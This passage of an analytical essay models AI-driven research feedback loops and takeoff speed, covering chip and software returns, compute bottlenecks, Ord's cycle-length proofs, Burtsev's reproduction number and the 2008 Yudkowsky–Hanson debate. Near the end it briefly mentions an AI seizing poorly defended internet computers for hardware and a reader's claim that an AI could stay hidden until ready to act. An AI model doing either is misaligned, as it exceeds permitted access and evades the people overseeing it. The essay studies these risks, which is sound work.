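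For growth to stay steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. The growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology is then β/λ. An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is 6.7% a year, so for chips

β/λ = 6.7/35 = 0.19.

This matches Jones's figure of about 0.2 for β when λ is 1. For the US economy as a whole, he finds a β of about 3, which means the difficulty rises much more steeply.

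The inverse of the ratio for chips gives the returns to research. Each doubling of research effort supports about five doublings of chip density. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a similar figure of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022.

Suppose that computers do all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The first doubling takes 2 years and makes the researchers twice as fast. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes 2 years and growth is exponential. If each needs only 1.15 times as much, as β = 0.2 implies, the second doubling takes 2 × 1.15/2 = 1.15 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

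| Case | λ | β | First three doublings (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brakes | 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 0.5 | infinite after 4 years |
| Difficulty as in chips | 1 | 0.2 | 2, 1.15, 0.66 | infinite after 4.7 years |
| Difficulty as in chips, with duplicated effort | 0.4 | 0.077 | 2, 1.6, 1.3 | infinite after 10 years |
| Exact offset | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | exponential |
| Difficulty as in the US economy | 1 | 3 | 2, 8, 32 | growth slows down |

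The third row uses the values in *GATE* and counts the extra computing power as more researchers rather than faster ones, because a single researcher who thinks faster has no one else's work to duplicate.

Chip density rose about 3-million-fold while the research effort needed rose 18-fold, so researchers who sped up with their chips would easily have kept up with the growing difficulty. Moore's law didn't accelerate because the people doing the research didn't speed up. For chips, then, the 18-fold rise suggests that AI could speed up its own progress, though people often cite it as a reason for doubt.

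The true difficulty probably rose more than 18-fold, because the count of researchers leaves out improvements in their tools. But even if better computers had made each researcher 1,000 times as productive, β would be only about two thirds with λ = 1, still low enough for growth to accelerate.

A more serious problem is that research also needs laboratories, test wafers and equipment. The figure of five doublings applies when all these inputs double together, but faster computers would directly increase only the thinking. With β/λ at 0.2, growth accelerates only if doing ten times as much thinking with the same laboratories achieves more than increasing every input 1.6-fold would. Nobody has measured this for chips. Jed's division between design and process development suggests that the answer differs between parts of the work.

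Forethought accepts that counting only the thinking and getting closer to physical limits would each reduce the figure of five, but expects it to stay above one. It estimates about a 65% chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Unlike the 18-fold rise, which was measured, this estimate is a judgement based on partial evidence.

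### Steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten

Jones's equation leaves out the generation time. In the equation, a better idea improves the researchers' computers at once, but in practice someone first has to manufacture the chips.

| Step | Approximate time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to make a new design in an existing factory | weeks | preparing the factory for the design |
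| Processing a wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips | 3 months | hundreds of steps, many of which must follow one another |
| Making as many new chips as there are already | 12 months | limited factory capacity |
| Building a factory | 2 to 4 years | construction, then installing and adjusting the machines |
| Developing a new kind of chip-printing machine | decades | physical experiments and a new supply chain |

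The first and third figures come from Forethought. It based the 12 months on how quickly Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had been doubling its revenue from them, and noted that developers could equip a few important projects sooner by giving them a larger share of the new chips. The chip maker TSMC started building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. Machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light took over thirty years to go from the first experiments in the 1980s to large-scale use around 2019.

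Better planning could shorten construction, and better simulations could replace some experiments. But a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast doesn't make a chemical etch a layer of silicon any faster. Not every improvement requires every step. A new chip design that an existing factory can make avoids the last two steps, while smaller transistors may require both.

Even a short fixed step changes the result. Suppose again that the first doubling takes 2 years, but faster thinking shortens only part of each cycle. The table shows how long 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, would take if research didn't get harder. Forethought thinks better chip technology could still add about that much before reaching physical limits.

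| Part of the cycle that stays fixed | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 4 years |
| 3 months | 8.5 years |
| 12 months | 22 years |
| All 24 months | 40 years |

A fixed step of 3 months, such as a training run, eventually makes growth exponential. If the fixed step takes 12 months, even infinitely fast thinking would cut the total time of 40 years by less than half. The forecast therefore depends more on the length of the fixed step than on how fast the researchers eventually become.

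The calculation assumes that each cycle brings only one doubling. Researchers who think much faster might use the wait to plan a larger improvement. If successive one-year cycles multiplied speed by 2, 4 and 16, the average doubling time within a cycle would fall from a year to three months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a cycle with a minimum length can't produce a singularity, however large the gains, but can still produce super-exponential growth.

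Skipping several generations of chips would be difficult because engineers learn from the wafers the factory produces, and they would have to predict the results of experiments that nobody had done. Building more factories would add chips without this difficulty, but that is a different feedback loop. AI software can improve without new chips, so the same equation can apply to it with a much shorter cycle.

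## AI systems that speed up AI research

Developers can improve AI software without new chips by finding better algorithms, cleaner training data or more efficient ways to run models. Yudkowsky compared fast feedback loops in this kind of improvement to a reactor's prompt neutrons, but he had no estimate of whether they could sustain themselves. Several researchers have since estimated this. Most of their central estimates are slightly above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, but the errors are large enough that the true value could be on either side. Two papers from 2026 also include how long each loop takes, which most earlier models leave out and which can change a forecast by years.

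### The standard equation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analysed this loop with a version of Jones's equation. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort, the equation is, apart from a constant,

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β).

As with chips, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for harder ideas.

In the simplest version, A measures efficiency. It doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling A therefore doubles E, and the equation becomes

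dA/dt = cA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

The growth rate of A is then cA^(r−1). If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder ideas and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and A^(1−r) falls in a straight line, as 1/A does in the hyperbolic case. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

t* = 1/((r − 1)g),

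where g is the growth rate at the start.

Many papers on the subject use r for a different number, the returns to research, λ/β. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can be far apart elsewhere. With the values for chips in *GATE*, the returns to research are 5.2 and the exponent r is 1.32. The returns to research are enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the exponent is needed to tell how sharply.

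Full automation would greatly increase the amount of research labor available. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. AI agents used about half a million tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, so the same computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. These companies have not reached full automation, but Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

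### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate the returns, researchers count how many times software efficiency doubled each time cumulative research effort doubled. The research organisation Epoch AI tried to improve these estimates in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a loop that slows down.

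Chan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39 and each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

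The same series reaches infinity at 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up, so that speed-up comes near the end of the period in which the equation could describe anything real. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, already less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes 16 days. Chan and colleagues note that there is no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow the loop.

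The estimated λ of 1.40 is also a reason for caution, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should keep the figure below 2. One likely reason for the high estimate is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate includes gains that came from larger computers. Some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind current language models, bring large gains only at large scale. If the returns to research stay at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, the value that Forethought uses, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months.

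Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how much judgement goes into a single estimate. It starts with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, then adjusts the resulting estimate for what the data leave out.

| Adjustment | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
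| Developers also improve systems after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the figure, and the downward ones then reduce it by 70%. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

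In Forethought's median case, the loop adds little speed. Each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before, so software would have to double about 20 times for the pace to double once. Forethought also assumes that the returns decline to zero as software approaches its limits, which it places 6 to 16 factors of ten away. The returns fall below 1 after a sixth of that distance, before software has doubled 20 times. Most of the speedup comes when AI takes over the research, which Forethought expects to make software progress about eight times faster. It gives a 60% chance that AI would then advance more in one year than in three years at its recent pace, and a 20% chance that it would advance more than in ten.

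Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for returns above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. They recommend targeted experiments. A reader replied that it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, since the equation applies only once AI can do the whole job.

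### Whether experiments cap the loop

A company can copy its AI researchers, but this doesn't give it more chips, which AI research needs for experiments as well as for thinking. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same computers, each can run only a thousandth as many experiments. How much the extra researchers help depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other.

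The table shows how much total research increases when thinking increases and computing power for experiments stays fixed. It uses the standard formula for a mix of the two, with thinking and experiments given equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 900 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | unlimited |
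| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion from software alone requires thinking and computing power to replace each other easily enough. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double the amount of research when computing power is fixed. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1. In its scenario, 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each researcher, which gives 900 times as much thinking. With an allowance for duplicated effort, this implies progress 15 times as fast, but Forethought uses a median of 8 to be cautious.

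According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that whether software alone could cause an explosion depends on the size of the experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, such an explosion is impossible. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If small experiments are enough, the limit may disappear. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, but they may learn little from a small experiment about what works at the largest scale.

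There is some evidence that computing power matters less than an equal weighting implies. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. In the formula with an elasticity of 1, this corresponds to a weight of 0.22 for experiments instead of 0.5. But these were guesses about a modest change to a human team, so they are weak evidence about a company with 900 times as much thinking per chip.

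Better judgement about which experiments to run would also allow more progress with a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict which research ideas will work better than human experts can. Halving the number of experiments needed has the same effect as doubling the computing power, so the cap in the last row of the table would rise as the models improved. These gains are limited, though, because even a model that chose perfectly would need to run at least one experiment.

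Sceptics such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought expects it to continue for several factors of ten. Both positions depend on how research would progress at ratios of cognitive labour to computing power that no laboratory has tried.

### Cycles that can't shrink to nothing

The standard equation leaves out the generation time for software, as it does for chips. For software, this includes the time needed to build an improvement into a system, test it and deploy the system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps. The nth cycle takes time T_n and ends with capability at A_n.

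Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The cycle times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shorter and shorter stretches.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level if the cycles continue forever.

Each cycle takes capability from one finite level to another, so no finite number of cycles can make it infinite. Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum. Capability must also grow without bound, which it won't do if the gains shrink too fast. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the total time is up.

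A minimum cycle length rules out a singularity. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 522 fit in a decade, and capability is still finite after 522 finite steps.

Larger gains can't make up for a failure of the Zeno condition, as one of Ord's comparisons shows. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth cycle, 25 months from the start, it has 620 digits. But it remains finite at every date, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. Now suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and only adds 1/n to capability. These times add up to about 100.6 years, so capability becomes infinite at that point, although halfway through that time it is only about 70.

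The distinction matters more in mathematics than it would to people living through such an explosion. Suppose every cycle takes half a year and can't get shorter. The table shows how long software would take to improve by 6 and by 16 orders of magnitude, Forethought's lowest and highest estimates of how far software is from its limits.

| Gain in each half-year cycle | 6 factors of ten | 16 factors of ten |
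|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles | 10 years | 27 years |
| Capability grows tenfold | 3 years | 8 years |
| Capability squares, starting from 2 | 2.5 years | 3 years |

If each cycle squares capability, six cycles take it from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4 billion and about 18 quintillion. Capability passes the highest estimate within three years, without a singularity. Nobody has shown that a cycle could bring such gains. But a proof that capability can't become infinite is no reassurance if it can reach every level that matters in six cycles.

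The example also shows why the doubling time can't replace the generation time. In the sixth cycle, capability doubles 32 times in half a year, or once every six days on average, but the cycle is no shorter than the earlier ones. The growth could become singular only if the generation time shrank.

In Ord's examples, a cycle takes decades for new chip-printing technology, months for a better training process, and seconds for a change to a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model.

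Developers could shorten the training loop by using some of their efficiency gains to finish each run sooner instead of making the next model more capable. Forethought tested a version of its model that includes this cost and reached about the same overall forecast. Ord expects every loop to have a minimum length all the same, and if each cycle brings the same proportional gain, he expects four phases:

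1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter, and growth is super-exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later cycle is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The cycles take about 4.7 years to reach that minimum, and capability multiplies by 4,096 in that time. Capability then doubles every month, reaching about 65,000 times its starting level at five years. Without the minimum, capability would follow the same path until month 56 but become infinite at exactly five years.

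### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences asks what happens to one small improvement as it passes through the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability on a logarithmic scale, which rises by the same amount every time the cost of a fixed set of tasks halves. A small improvement has two effects. It makes later research more productive, and it uses up an opportunity, so the next improvement is harder. Burtsev's reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

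R = recursive gain × share of the gain that survives ÷ rise in difficulty.

The share that survives is less than 1 if, for example, people reject some of the AI's work or never build it into the next system. Suppose an improvement could make later research 4% more productive, three quarters of this gain survives, and the next improvement is 2% harder. Then R is 0.04 × 0.75/0.02, or 1.5, and the improvement's effect grows from cycle to cycle. If R were below 1, the effect would fade.

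The speed depends on the delay, τ, between an improvement and its effect on research. Let y be a small extra gain in capability, v the speed of research, g the surviving gain and h the rise in difficulty, so that R = g/h. Burtsev's equation is

dy/dt = −vh·y(t) + vg·y(t − τ).

The first term shows the extra difficulty, which research meets at once. The second shows the extra productivity, which arrives only after the delay. If y grows as e^(st), dividing by vh gives

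s/(vh) + 1 = R·e^(−sτ).

When research is very fast, s/(vh) is close to zero, so e^(sτ) = R and

s = ln(R)/τ.

This is the growth rate of a chain reaction, with R in place of k. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the doubling time is 0.5 × ln(2)/ln(1.5) ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

More computers or staff raise v, and with it the growth of y, but they can't push the doubling time below ten months without changing R or the delay. Slower research can make the doubling time much longer. At the starting speed and difficulty of Burtsev's baseline scenario, with an R of 1.5, the extra gain would double only every 18 years. A loop could therefore be above the threshold for a long time before anyone noticed an acceleration, like a reactor with k just above 1.

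Burtsev then simulates five scenarios that differ only in the recursive gain. They run from the present through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across tasks, to superintelligence. The column for the highest R follows from his formulas.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
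| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The interval between AGI and superintelligence falls from 72 years to less than half a year. Burtsev stresses that these numbers follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. He set the 24-year baseline to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and chose half a year as a plausible delay. No direct measurements constrain the recursive gain, the share that survives or the rise in difficulty, and he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour.

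The 72-year figure depends heavily on where he placed superintelligence. He put AGI at 50% of the way to the limit of the present research approach and superintelligence at 80%, and progress without feedback slows sharply near the limit. Moving superintelligence to 70% would reduce the figure to 32 years. The relative effect of feedback is more informative than the dates. A feedback loop can matter without crossing the threshold. In the smooth scenario, R never exceeds 0.2, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

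In the rapid scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI, which is less than the half-year delay before new AI systems contribute to research. The systems that do the research leading to superintelligence are therefore all from before AGI. The speed comes from improvements already under way when AGI arrives. If people waited for AGI before trying to slow the process, most of the work behind the next step would already have begun.

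A loop can also run through several laboratories. Suppose that each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, which copies what it can. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that are each below the threshold exchange results freely and take 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence. Three laboratories that are more secretive, one of them at the threshold by itself, take 6.1 years. Safety tests that assess one company at a time could miss such a loop.

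### How far the chain-reaction formula applies

Burtsev's model and the standard equation share a threshold. If capability in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of A in the standard equation, the recursive gain is λ and the rise in difficulty is β, so without losses R equals λ/β, the returns to research. At the threshold, a reactor (k = 1) runs at constant power, but software (R = 1) keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. In the software loop, the logarithm of capability corresponds to the number of neutrons. When the logarithm doubles, capability squares, which is why an R of 2 and a half-year delay can lead to gains like those in the squaring example.

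As in a reactor, a delay can greatly change the forecast. The averages from Chan and colleagues give an R of 1.39. Suppose that every improvement takes half a year to reach the research, as in Burtsev's scenarios, and that software has been improving at today's pace until AI takes over. The tenfold acceleration then takes nearly five years instead of 17 months. By that time, software has improved more than a trillionfold, compared with a few hundredfold without the delay. Progress is slower because the AI researchers are always half a year out of date, while the problems they face get harder with each new advance. Forethought's estimates allow for the possibility that software could reach its limits before the tenfold acceleration.

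Some improvements probably take effect in less than half a year. A more efficient way to run an existing model, for example, can reach the AI researchers within days. If such improvements could sustain the loop by themselves, the slower ones would no longer limit its speed, just as delayed neutrons no longer limit the speed of a chain reaction once prompt neutrons can sustain it alone. Testing this would require separate estimates of R for the fast and slow improvements, which nobody has made.

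Progress in AI research changes both R and the delay, whereas k in Fermi's pile stayed nearly constant unless someone adjusted the pile. In Burtsev's temporary takeoff, R starts at 1.5, rises to 2.1 as the laboratory learns to use more of the AI's work, and falls to 0.6 by the time of superintelligence. A new research approach could raise R again. A growth rate calculated from today's R therefore becomes inaccurate as research progresses.

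Neutrons can be counted, but AI capability has no agreed unit. Existing estimates of the returns to AI research use training efficiency, although the number of AI systems available to do research depends more directly on how efficiently they run. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether training and running efficiency have similar returns. Ord points out that models built on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, and a million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would.

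Whether growth is exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the odds have grown exponentially. The squaring example also depends on the scale, because a starting capability measured as 2 explodes when it is squared repeatedly, while the same capability measured as 1 never changes.

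The choice of scale matters less for whether growth ends in a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But a measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system makes one mistake in a hundred tasks, then one in a million, then none, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite while its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord has the same concern about time horizons, a common measure of AI progress based on how long a task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task rather than unlimited intelligence.

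Better data would help with some of this. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, and Chan and colleagues want to know how those companies divide spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. But no measurement over a limited period can establish the long-run course, because whether a singularity occurs depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

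Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord notes that if the pattern continues, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. Someone who fitted the standard equation to the growth rate and how fast it was rising at the end of the third month would get an r of about 2.1 and predict a singularity three months later. The same calculation would put the singularity a year away if done after one year, and two years away if done after two years.

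## The 2008 argument that AI would take off in under a week or over a century

Models of software feedback with delays of a few months per cycle tend to produce a takeoff lasting several months to a few decades. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a takeoff of about that length was unlikely. He expected self-improvement either to stall or to carry an AI far past human ability within days, because he saw nothing in physics or computing that favours human timescales. His argument combines claims about the shape and speed of growth, and the claim about speed needs more support than he gave it.

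### The soft takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky began with processes in which the improver stays the same. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the brains of human ancestors, and the brains improved at a steady or slowly rising rate. People whose brains hardly changed then improved their technology exponentially or somewhat faster. An AI that rewrites its own design changes the improver too. Yudkowsky thought this feedback should either accelerate rapidly or peter out as improvements stop leading to further ones. Growth could stay at a pace people can follow only if diminishing returns offset the feedback almost exactly. He called this narrow possibility the "soft takeoff keyhole".

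The equation for software progress shows what he had in mind. Let capability A start at 1, and let g be its growth rate at the start:

dA/dt = gA^r.

The keyhole is r = 1, the boundary between growth that slows down and growth that ends in a singularity. Nothing about research obliges r to take that value, so steady exponential growth would indeed be a coincidence. But a takeoff can last a human length of time without being exponential. For any r other than 1, the time A takes to grow a thousandfold is

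T = (1 − 1000^(1−r))/((r − 1)g).

The table assumes that g is 100% a year.

| r | What growth does | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slows down | 61 years |
| 0.8 | slows down | 15 years |
| 1 | stays exponential | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | becomes infinite after 5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | becomes infinite after 2 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 | becomes infinite after 1 year | 1 year |

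All of these takeoffs last between a week and a century. At this starting rate, a takeoff would last less than six days only if r were above about 64, and more than 160 years only if r were below about 0.32. The keyhole is therefore very wide for a takeoff on a human timescale, although it is narrow for exactly exponential growth.

If the starting rate g were 100,000 times higher, the last row would read five minutes. The argument therefore depends on g jumping sharply when AI takes over the research, and Yudkowsky offered reasons to expect this. Processors ran at 2 billion steps a second, while nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. An AI might also acquire far more hardware all at once. He imagined an AI that needed another fifty years to make its planned changes, until it took over the poorly defended computers on the internet. He allowed that 10,000 times the computing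 power might make it only ten times as fast. That would reduce the fifty years to five, which is still a human timescale, but he expected the gains to compound from there.

### The antiprediction

The claim about speed comes from *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky calls a forecast an antiprediction if it sounds startling only because people give too much weight to the few possibilities they know. His example is a man who puts his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty, since he will either win or not. "You won't win" sounds like a bold claim to this man, but it covers every combination of balls except one. Yudkowsky thought television aliens showed the same mistake. Predicting that real aliens won't have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand takes no special knowledge.

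He then applied the idea to time. The Planck time, a unit that physicists derive from the constants of nature, is 5 × 10^−44 seconds, so a week is about 10^49 Planck times. On a logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, he saw nothing special about the region where humans live. He concluded that if an AI on 2 GHz processors takes off at all, it will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 sequential steps or more than 10^19, because the region between them "isn't all that wide a target".

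His arithmetic is correct:

10^15/(2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days

10^19/(2 × 10^9) = 5 billion seconds, or 158 years.

He rounded these to a week and a century. He added that an AI on the slow side would lose out to a faster one, so in practice he was forecasting a takeoff in under a week. But an AI that takes ten years to take off can still come first if nobody builds a faster one in those ten years.

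Counting in processor steps makes the argument look more technical than it is, because the excluded range is defined in human units of time, from a week to a century, and the clock speed only converts it into steps. On processors ten times as fast, the range would run from about 10^16 to 10^20 steps, and Yudkowsky would have had just as much reason to exclude it.

Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offered it to show how a forecast close to pure ignorance can sound amazing. He had other reasons to expect a fast takeoff, such as the fact that human brains are much more powerful than chimpanzee brains despite their similar design, and he thought any one of these reasons might be enough on its own. The naive version still deserves attention because it is the only one of these arguments that yields a number.

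### Which range of timescales?

To turn ignorance into a probability, someone has to choose a prior, a distribution that states what to believe before seeing any evidence. Yudkowsky's prior gives equal probability to each factor of ten. If the possible durations run from a to b, the chance that the true one lies between c and d is

log(d/c)/log(b/a).

A logarithmic scale is sensible for a quantity whose size is unknown, because the step from one day to ten days equals the step from one year to ten years, and the result is the same in seconds as in years. If every second up to the age of the universe were equally likely instead, a takeoff of less than a week would be almost impossible.

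But a logarithmic prior needs limits, because without them its total probability is infinite and the formula gives no answer. The table shows how the choice of limits changes the probability for the band between 5.8 days and 158 years, with percentages rounded.

| Range of possible durations | Shorter than the band | In the band | Longer than the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
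| One step of a 2 GHz processor to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| One second to a million years | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| One hour to a thousand years | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| One day to a century | 17% | 83% | 0% |

The band from a week to a century covers four factors of ten in every row except the last, where the range ends before the band does. The total range shrinks from 61 factors of ten in the first row to seven in the fourth. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows easily from the widest range. But if the range is an hour to a thousand years, which many people would find reasonable for a research project, the answer most likely falls in the band he excluded.

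The widest range is also hard to defend. Of its 61 factors of ten, 34 cover times shorter than a single processor step, in which no AI on such processors could take off. Removing them doubles the band's share to 15%. Knowing more about AI narrows the range further. If a takeoff needs at least one training run of three months, for example, the band holds 78% of the remaining range up to a thousand years, or 26% up to the age of the universe.

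The lottery's organisers build a machine to make every combination equally likely, so an even spread over combinations matches how the draw works. No such mechanism picks the length of a takeoff evenly from a logarithmic scale. The man in the interview and Yudkowsky both spread their belief evenly over a set of possibilities, but we can tell which set is right only for the lottery.

### Objections and replies

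A reader called Phil pressed Yudkowsky on how the process would begin. He argued that people would do all the work on the AI, perhaps for many years, until it became very intelligent. Even then, it would rely on the human economy for a while, for instance to build its parts. Phil agreed that things would eventually move too fast for people, and was questioning only the first year or decade. He complained that Yudkowsky kept defending the point they agreed on as if it settled how the process would start.

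Phil also noted that Yudkowsky had given up on predicting the course of a takeoff with mathematics, and asked how he could then allow an hour or a day but rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. He said astronomers may be unable to predict the exact path of the asteroid Apophis, but they can estimate the size of the "keyhole" it would have to pass through to hit Earth. Astronomers can also estimate the chance of a collision, because they have tracked Apophis and can compare the size of the keyhole with the uncertainty in its path. For a takeoff, the size of that uncertainty is itself in dispute.

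In the same reply Yudkowsky compared human timescales to livable temperatures. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, so a place like Earth is an anomaly. Yet a living room is nearly always about 20°C, because people built it and heat it, and the temperature of the wider universe doesn't help predict that. Likewise, for Phil's reason, the range of all physical timescales may be a poor guide to the timescale of a machine that people build, pay for and supply with chips.

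Another reader objected to the idea of a keyhole. The constant m in the equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, can take any value. The reader argued that no value is special and no line separates fast from slow, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate m. Yudkowsky agreed that no timescale is special, but he took this as a reason to expect an extreme value. Estimating m is better where possible, because even a rough estimate outweighs a prior spread over 61 factors of ten.

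One reader defended the fast view, saying that a takeoff would probably take less than six months. The reader added that people couldn't respond even if it took that long, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to act. If so, the difference between a week and six months matters less.

### Hanson and Christiano

Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2008, expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as many people improving many technologies over decades or longer, with no single moment of takeoff. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post, apparently Hanson, put the chance that a single AI would suddenly shoot ahead and take over the world below 1%, but added that even 1% would be a serious risk. This estimate is compatible with very fast growth across a whole economy, which Hanson's own sequence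 of growth periods allows.

According to the same essay, Yudkowsky thought the takeoff could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting, but not decades. Much of that range falls between a week and a century, which the naive version of the argument ruled out.

Christiano later took over the gradual side of the debate. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in one year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His main reason was that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it. The mediocre AI would already speed up research, so growth would pass through intermediate speeds before becoming extreme.

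Yudkowsky answered, as he had about Intel's engineers, that past progress reflects the speed of the people who did the research. He argued that minds running a million times as fast would hardly need eighteen months to produce the next generation of computers. Christiano accepted that AI could lead to runaway growth, but didn't think this made a sudden jump likely. He also thought Yudkowsky inferred too much from the human brain. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, so they would pick up such gains as they went along.

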